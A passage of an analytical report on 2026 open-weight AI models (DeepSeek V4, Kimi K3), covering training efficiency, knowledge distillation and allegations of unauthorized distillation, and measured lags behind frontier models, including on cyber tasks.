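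Gains in training efficiency look smaller. On MMLU-Pro, the base version of V3.2 scored 65.5%, the smaller V4-Flash 68.3% and V4-Pro 73.5%. By the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated for this test, V4-Flash's improvement is equivalent to using about 1.5 times the compute, and V4-Pro's to about 3.2 times. V4-Flash took about three-quarters as much training compute as V3, and V4-Pro almost three times as much, so training efficiency improved only about 1.9-fold for V4-Flash and 1.1-fold for V4-Pro in roughly a year and a half. At a steady 3-fold a year, it would have improved 5.2-fold. However, one multiple-choice test is weak evidence, and V4-Pro nearly doubled V3.2's score on a test of factual knowledge.

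Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a summary of fixed size and corrects it after each token, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the text. The other 24 use a version of DeepSeek's MLA to look up details that the summary may have lost. K3 picks 16 of 896 experts for each token and halves the size of the data it sends to them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that these changes, along with better data and training, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into performance as Kimi K2, its predecessor from a year earlier. That is slightly below the 3-fold annual gain in the earlier examples.

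The models have also grown:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
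| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | 1–2 × 10²⁵ |

The last column uses the same six-operations rule and leaves out reinforcement learning. The K3 range is based on the assumption that Moonshot used at least as much text as for K2 and no more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. If so, K3 took three to seven times K2's compute. With the claimed 2.5-fold efficiency gain included, effective compute grew 8- to 17-fold from K2 to K3, and more than half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from extra compute.

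It is less clear which chips the newer models were trained on. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) reports that K2 used H800s, like V3. DeepSeek tested V4's communication software on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, but this does not show which chips it used for training. Moonshot's announcement of K3 mentions running some evaluations on the H20, another Nvidia chip made for export, but does not name the training hardware.

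Outside evaluators rate K3 well above earlier open-weight models. It scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* puts the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 51.1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 45 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* page gives K3's predecessor a score of 141. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) gives K3 a preliminary score of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about 160. The K3 estimate relies partly on Moonshot's own published results.

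K3's extra size makes it harder to credit its performance to efficiency. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* cites a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models were similar in size to a 1.5-trillion-parameter model. If so, K3 is nearly twice as large as some of the models it beats. The remark is secondhand and probably refers to models that OpenAI has since replaced.

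According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot believes that open-weight developers improved post-training while most of their models stayed near a trillion parameters, and that the gap to the best closed models will widen unless these developers scale up pre-training again. This fits Amodei's view, in the passage Josephson quotes, that companies put their efficiency savings entirely into training smarter models, up to the limit of their money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3, priced at $15 per million output tokens, with R1, which was a cheap substitute for closed models.

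### Who adopted the methods

Other open-weight developers were the quickest to use DeepSeek's designs. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an architecture similar to V3's, with the number of experts raised from 256 to 384. For K3, Moonshot also refined V3's load balancing and, according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), borrowed V4's method of training several specialist models and merging their skills into one. DeepSeek in turn trained V4 with Muon, an optimizer that Moonshot had helped adapt to large models. V4 also uses a technique from OpenAI that stabilizes training by limiting extreme values, so Chinese developers have drawn on a frontier developer's ideas too.

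The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) shows what a newcomer can attempt with the published designs. A.X K2 is part of a South Korean government project to build national AI models. It has 688 billion parameters, uses 33 billion per token and, like V3, selects eight of 256 experts. Its developers planned for 512 Nvidia B200s running for about 70 days, or 860,000 chip-hours. The cluster would draw roughly a megawatt. It is small by frontier standards, but few universities or startups could get one without government help.

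Some of the methods work on much smaller models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that in tests on models with 5–15 billion parameters, KDA reduced loss by about 0.02 and raised MMLU-Pro scores by 5 points compared with a similar method, so the developers adopted it. Moonshot had also tried K3's attention layout on a small model first. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds the same pattern of layers in Kimi-Linear-48B, which is 58 times smaller than K3. Sparse experts also help at modest sizes. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model that uses 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters per token scored within a few points of a dense 32-billion-parameter model on every benchmark.

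These results weaken Josephson's view that V3's most important methods need large scale, at least for sparse experts. The view fits V3's communication methods better, because they hide delays from network traffic between machines. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, but someone training on a single machine has no such traffic.

Many small developers build on the released weights instead of training a model from scratch. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes new "Chimera" variants made by combining DeepSeek models, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers further training of V4 on Huawei hardware. The growing size of the models makes this harder. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026), engineers at the company Applied Compute report that fine-tuning K3 strained their training system so much that they had to redesign parts of it.

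Frontier developers rarely publish their designs, so it is harder to find out which methods they adopted. Among large American companies, Nvidia has the clearest link to DeepSeek. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3's experts work essentially like those in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces part of that design to DeepSeek. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have used any of the published methods, or found them first, without outsiders knowing.

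### Reading the case under a power cap

People who expect efficiency to spread capabilities can point to V3's small cluster and to how quickly others copied its design. DeepSeek, a follower, used a 3-megawatt cluster to train a model comparable to the leading closed ones, then released the weights and explained its methods. Even K3's main training run would take only 4–9 megawatts if it ran for 100 days on about 2,800 to 6,000 H100s. New York's pause on data centers of 50 megawatts or more would not have affected a cluster that small. Reinforcement learning and experiments would add to the computing needed, and less efficient chips would need more power.

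The other side can point out that DeepSeek was a well-funded company with thousands of advanced chips and engineers who could rewrite the software that ran on them, not a small developer in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek and Moonshot both used their efficiency gains to train larger models, and Moonshot itself says K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The American leaders also faced no power cap, so the case is not evidence of how a follower would fare against a capped leader.

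K3's results also vary by capability, which a single comparison with the frontier would hide. It took first place on a web-development leaderboard within hours of its launch. But on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

DeepSeek was short of chips, and some of its methods would help less if electricity were the limit instead. Using fewer parameters per token saves both chips and energy, but keeping every part of a chip busy saves chips and can make each one draw more power. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its communication software uses computing, memory and networking so heavily at once that the chips slow down to stay within their power limits. It recommends that manufacturers allow more power per chip, but a developer already at its electricity limit could use that extra power only by running fewer chips.

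Moonshot's shortage of compute for serving customers is closer to what a power cap would cause. Krywko reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after announcing K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A week later it released the weights, as it had already planned. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that releasing weights lets a company reach users through other companies' computing capacity. A developer without enough electricity to serve its customers could do the same, and its model would spread using other companies' power. The incentive is strongest for a follower seeking wider use, because a frontier developer that releases its best weights gives up much of the revenue it gets from exclusive access.

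## How distillation passes capabilities from frontier models to others

DeepSeek published V3's weights and methods, but a follower can also learn from a model whose developer publishes neither. It can send the model many requests and train its own model on the replies. This is distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a usually stronger teacher model. The follower gets some of the results of the leader's research without learning how the leader achieved them. Distillation could help explain why followers catch up sooner than shared efficiency gains alone would allow.

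### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* wanted to compress a company's own large model into one cheap enough to serve many users. Their method uses the probabilities behind a model's answer as well as the answer itself. A language model gives every possible next token a score, zᵢ, and converts the scores into probabilities:

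qᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a teacher has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and considers only three words:

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| Sydney | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| banana | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

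A student model trained on ordinary text learns only that the next word after "The capital of Australia is" is "Canberra". If it also trains on the teacher's probabilities, it learns that "Sydney" is a much more reasonable mistake than "banana". Hinton and colleagues argue that these relative probabilities contain much of what a model has learned about how to generalize.

The student trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

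loss = (1 − λ) × [−ln q(actual next token)] + λ × [−T² × Σᵢ pᵢ × ln qᵢ]

The left-hand part is the ordinary training loss. The right-hand part is smallest when the student's probabilities, qᵢ, match the teacher's, pᵢ, with both at temperature T. The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts, and the factor T² stops the right-hand part from losing influence as the temperature rises. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss with a small extra term for stability. The student models did best at T = 1 and learned about as well from the teacher alone (λ = 1) as from the best mixture of the two parts.

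Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

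### What a follower can learn through an API

Followers usually cannot see a closed model's probabilities. They can still train on its text, with the loss

−ln q(token the teacher wrote)

A teacher that samples at T = 1 writes each word as often as its probability implies, so the student learns the same thing over many samples, only more slowly. In the example, the teacher would write "Sydney" about once in 21 attempts and "banana" about once in 420.

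The teacher's text gives the student more to learn from when it includes a reasoning trace, which shows the steps that led to the final answer.

| Access to the teacher | What the student can learn from |
|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Probabilities for every token, text, reasoning traces, and the teacher's predictions on the student's own attempts |
| API that shows reasoning | Text, reasoning traces, and the teacher's comments or grades |
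| API that hides reasoning | Answers, actions, and the teacher's comments or grades |

Open-weight models are therefore the most convenient teachers, although the strongest models are usually closed.

### When distilling beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's loss. Its predictions were accurate to about 1%. A teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss.

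Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training when text or compute was limited, as long as the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough of both, ordinary training did at least as well. The larger the student, the more compute ordinary training needs to catch up. A developer that wants only one model and has no teacher is better off training that model directly.

The cost of each step explains why an existing teacher matters so much. Let N be a model's number of parameters and D its number of training tokens, with S for the student and T for the teacher. Then, roughly,

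total compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

These terms cover training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. Take a student with 8 billion parameters that learns from a trillion tokens, and a teacher with 80 billion that trained on 15 trillion. The last column uses the earlier follower's cluster at 40% utilization:

| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s |
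|---|---|---|
| Train the student | 4.8 × 10²² | 1.4 days |
| Run the teacher | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4.6 days |
| Train the teacher | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 208 days |

If someone else has trained the teacher and released its weights, the follower pays for about 3% of the total. If the teacher is closed, its developer's chips also generate the outputs, which the follower buys at the API price.

Busbridge and colleagues found a "capacity gap", in which improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse because the student can no longer imitate it well. A small developer with a small model may therefore gain little from access to the best teacher.

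### From copying style to copying reasoning

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT transferred much less of its capability than they seemed to. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but these models had learned to write confident, well-organized answers that were often wrong. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, they did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse.

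Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia, a model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous amount of imitation data or better base models.

Followers now have better base models, and they can train on reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with R1 and trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly by reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled version did better on every test:

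| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

A student model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on problems it always fails, but a teacher's trace gives it a complete solution even to those. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their performance on AIME. The comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning leaves out the cost of training R1, so it applies only to someone who already has a teacher.

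Distillation still transfers some capabilities better than others. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. But it scored below GPT-4o on GPQA (33.8% against 49.9%) and LiveCodeBench (16.9% against 32.9%). This fits the 2023 finding that imitation works best on tasks the training samples cover. A small model can learn a method for solving mathematics problems more easily than it can learn a large model's knowledge of science.

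### Long agent tasks

Long tasks are harder to learn by imitation than short ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that a teacher's recorded attempts, called trajectories, contain only the situations the teacher met. If a student has a 2% chance of departing from the teacher's path at each step, only 36% of its attempts are still on that path after 50 steps. In the rest, it faces situations for which it has no examples.

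Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, compared four teachers on tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. Each teacher supplied 8,100 successful trajectories on the same tasks, which the researchers used to train two Qwen3 students. They tested all the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | 8-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
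|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Students learned the most from the weakest agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the least from the strongest, Claude. This is probably because DeepSeek more often inspected a file or folder before changing it, so its trajectories showed a routine the student could reuse. Claude took fewer steps and checked less. When Yang and colleagues excluded the inspection steps from training, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. A 32-billion-parameter student trained even on 2,500 failed DeepSeek trajectories scored 16.1%, higher than one trained on 8,100 successful trajectories from Claude.

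All the students remained far below their teachers. More and better-chosen data helped, and the larger student reached 24.3%, about seven times its original score, after training on 15,300 trajectories. An open-weight teacher may therefore be more useful than a frontier model for small students. That might not hold for a student with a trillion parameters, which could be better at imitating a terse teacher.

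Recent methods try to help the student after it has departed from what the teacher would do. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) notes that early mistakes accumulate and make the teacher's later guidance less effective, even when the teacher responds to the student's own attempts. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher sometimes takes over during the student's attempt. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 10.1 points higher than with the best competing method on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. The gains were largest on tasks where later steps depended heavily on earlier ones.

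Distillation can work without access to the teacher's probabilities or reasoning. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as an adviser that the student can consult during training. Afterwards the student succeeded on 59.8% of tasks without the adviser, compared with 47.5% when the researchers allowed consultation but left out the distillation step. On software tasks outside its training, a student with 9 billion parameters came within 0.3 points of a 35-billion-parameter model, though that model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) used only a teacher's actions to train students that could already reason. The students adopted the teacher's way of handling long tasks but kept their own style of reasoning. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore makes distillation harder but does not prevent it.

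### The dispute over unauthorized distillation

Companies routinely distill their own models, and many developers let others distill their open-weight models. The dispute is about followers that train on a closed model's outputs in violation of its owner's terms.

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI released a memo to the China committee of the US House of Representatives that accused DeepSeek of distillation. The memo alleged that DeepSeek had continued to take data from ChatGPT over the previous year, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax,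 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the companies targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations, and he cited a report by Google's threat intelligence group. The same month, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he warned of products that match American models on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

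The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation in a September advisory. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and they describe distillation as the "core" of the companies' strategy.

China's government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives a different origin for the model's reasoning than these accusations do, though it is not a reply to them. According to the paper, the examples used to begin R1's training came from R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek model that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's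 correct solutions, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them to be more readable.

All sides have an interest in their version being believed. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips. It argues that people wrongly take these companies' progress as a sign that the controls have failed. It reports high confidence in its attributions and some corroboration from other companies, but outsiders cannot inspect the account records. DeepSeek benefits from appearing to have worked independently. The rules are also contested, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

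American companies have responded by looking for unusual patterns of use, checking customers' identities more strictly and sharing information about suspicious accounts. The September advisory also recommends altering replies to suspected distillers to make the replies less useful for training. Distillers can make themselves harder to identify by sending requests through intermediaries. Martindale reports that stopping direct collection may be fairly simple, but that it is harder to prevent distillers from buying other people's conversations with a model.

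### How much of the followers' progress it explains

Anthropic, one of the accusers, attributes the Chinese companies' rapid progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Both claims are judgments, not measurements, and good estimates are scarce. Mertens and colleagues include teacher models, better data and engineering in each company's "secret sauce", so their results don't show how much distillation alone contributed.

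The volume of data gives some idea of what distillation could have done. Assume that each exchange Anthropic reported contained 5,000 tokens, which is consistent with the advisory's "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges":

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Exchanges relative to R1's 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 0.2 times |
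| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 4 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 65 billion | 16 times |

Moonshot's 17 billion tokens would be about 0.1% of Kimi K2's training text. That is too little to replace pre-training, but 800,000 samples were enough to change how the models distilled from R1 reasoned. At K3's output price of $15 per million tokens, the data would cost about $255,000. Distillation could therefore have saved Moonshot much of the cost of discovering how to train good agents, but it could not have supplied most of the model's general knowledge. The true totals may be higher, because these figures cover only one American company.

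The evidence is weaker for R1. The advisory lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 came out in July 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek therefore could not have used any of them to train the original R1, released in January 2025, or its May update. It could have used them for later versions of V3, such as V3.2 from December, but that is after the period the advisory gives. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough, so these errors do not rule out distillation for R1.

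DeepSeek also provides evidence that a model can learn to reason without a reasoning teacher. It applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. R1's best 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5%, so a teacher still helps a lot, though the two experiments used different base models.

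The advisory alleges that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July, so this data could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot allegedly used older Claude models too.

The followers' lag gives a rough upper limit on how much distillation helps them catch up. At the earlier growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute should be 1.6 years behind. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind in 2026. To explain the difference of about 15 months, something that helps only followers would have to multiply their effective compute by about 6.2. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the unexplained part falls to about nine months. Any tuning for benchmarks, and any tendency of followers to put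 more of their compute into training, would explain some of that remainder. Distillation may well account for several months of the faster catch-up, especially in coding and agent tasks.

A better estimate would come from training the same large model twice, with and without a frontier model's outputs. DeepSeek did something close to this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only the followers could easily run this test on a model like K3, and finding a large benefit would support their accusers.

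### Distillation under a power cap

A developer short of electricity has a strong reason to distill its own models, because a smaller model takes less power to serve. The earlier developer with 300 megawatts uses half to serve customers and half for training. If a distilled model can handle 80% of requests with a fifth of the energy per request, serving customers takes 54 megawatts instead of 150. The developer can use the 96 megawatts saved for training, an increase of 64%. Producing a student like the 8-billion-parameter one above would occupy the 150-megawatt training cluster for only about an hour and a half.

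A power cap would do little to stop followers from distilling. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating the 65 billion tokens in MiniMax's row takes about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at 4% utilization this needs about 135 megawatt-hours, which a 150-megawatt site uses in under an hour. If scarce power doubled API prices, Moonshot's data would cost about $510,000, still a small expense for a company that trains models like K3.

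Lack of access to models is a more serious constraint. If a leader keeps its strongest model for internal research, followers can distill only the weaker ones it sells. Suppose the internal model is six months ahead of the public one. A follower that trails the public model by four months is then ten months behind the leader's best. A developer would have reason to withhold a model both to save power and to prevent distillation.

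Followers could still learn from open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw once released. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, an open-weight model was the best teacher. Once one follower releases a capable open-weight model, others can distill it using its full output probabilities. Distillation would therefore keep spreading existing capabilities even if the leaders stopped selling access to new ones.

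Distillation would be less useful for reaching new capabilities. DeepSeek's paper describes it as economical and effective but suggests that further advances may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. If a power cap slowed the leading developers, better teacher models would appear less often. To keep the same pace, followers would have to make more discoveries themselves and pay for the failed experiments that distillation had let them avoid.

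## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The last section's estimate of what distillation contributes relied on open-weight models trailing the frontier by about four months, a figure that comes from a single index. Other methods give lags of two to ten months for open-weight models in 2026.

### From scores to months

To calculate a lag, researchers take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first did as well:

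lag = date of comparison − first date a closed model reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example of this lag. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, although Kimi's score had not changed.

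On December 3, Kimi was 31 points behind the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. The gap in points changes only when someone releases a better model, while the lag in time grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

The two measures can also diverge over longer periods, because roughly

gap in points = lag in months × points the frontier gains per month

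In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an average of four months, which implies that the frontier was gaining about 2 points a month. Progress then sped up to about 2.8 points a month, from about 160 for Claude Fable 5 in June to a record 174 for Fable 5.2, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November. At that pace, an open-weight model that stayed four months behind would trail by 11 points instead of 8. The lag in months is a better guide to when a capability becomes available to download, while the gap in points is a better guide to who wins customers in the meantime.

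### Three months, four months or six

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months and about 7 points between January 2023 and October 2025. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, they trailed by an average of four months and 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). These averages cover every day in each period, so they include the weeks when the best open-weight model had been out for a while.

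The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it uses a generous rule that counts an open-weight model as caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) scored 148.2 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150.0, but their uncertainty ranges (145–155 and 146–158) overlap almost completely, so K2.5 may count as having caught up. If the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher, the average lag in 2026 rises from four months to six.

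Raschka measures the lag on the day the weights come out, when it is shortest. By that method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 when it came out on December 1. If a model comes out 64 days behind and remains the best open-weight model for 60 days, its lag averages 94 days. Published figures therefore differ partly because researchers measure the lag at different times.

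### Public tests and private ones

The choice of test affects the measured gap more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI used a statistical method from school examinations that works like the Elo ratings described earlier, with each task treated as an opponent. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

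V4-Pro did much better on familiar tests than on new ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, it scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models translate a program into another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek's model scored poorly on them.

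The same difference appears across a wider set of 17 benchmarks. In spring 2026, open-weight models were about 8–10 months behind closed ones on the eight benchmarks with private questions and 4–6 months behind on the nine with public questions. These figures come from about 110 cases in which a closed model passed a score threshold first and an open-weight model passed it later. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that R1 passed 4.3 months later.

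A model can score well on a public test without a matching gain in general ability. The test's questions may have ended up in the training data, or the developer may have trained the model on many similar tasks. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers do it more aggressively. The lag could be even longer on real work than on private tests, since developers also train on the kinds of task that are easy to turn into a benchmark.

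Some errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. Evaluators often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Evaluators also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck. OpenAI has had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, so that test is not fully private. These errors probably explain some of the difference between public and private tests, but CAISI ran V4-Pro on its own cloud servers, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the setup, and still found an eight-month lag.

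### Long tasks and cyberattacks

Earlier sections suggested that followers should trail most on long, open-ended tasks. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months on METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months in Mozilla's fit, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks

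2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. When Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, an open-weight model would have managed about seven.

However, METR has tested few open-weight models. As of spring 2026, its latest result for a Chinese model was for a November 2025 version of Kimi K2. That version had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, which implies a lag of more than eight months.

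The best evidence on long tasks comes from computer security. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The models attempted 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, and several simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), trailed the closed models by four months on the narrow tasks and almost seven on the network attacks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a step lacks the skill for it or has lost track of a long plan.

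CAISI's tests of the same model, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), put its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index the lag is much shorter, as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated. Two models therefore have very different lags depending on the test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
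|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Long network attacks (AISI) | more than 7 months | almost 7 months |
| Overall, including unpublished tests (CAISI) | 8 months | 6 months |

Kimi K3 narrowed some of these gaps but did not close them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks that required a working exploit of a browser component, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Average scores obscure this kind of difference because they give credit for partial progress, but only a complete exploit is of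 much use to an attacker.

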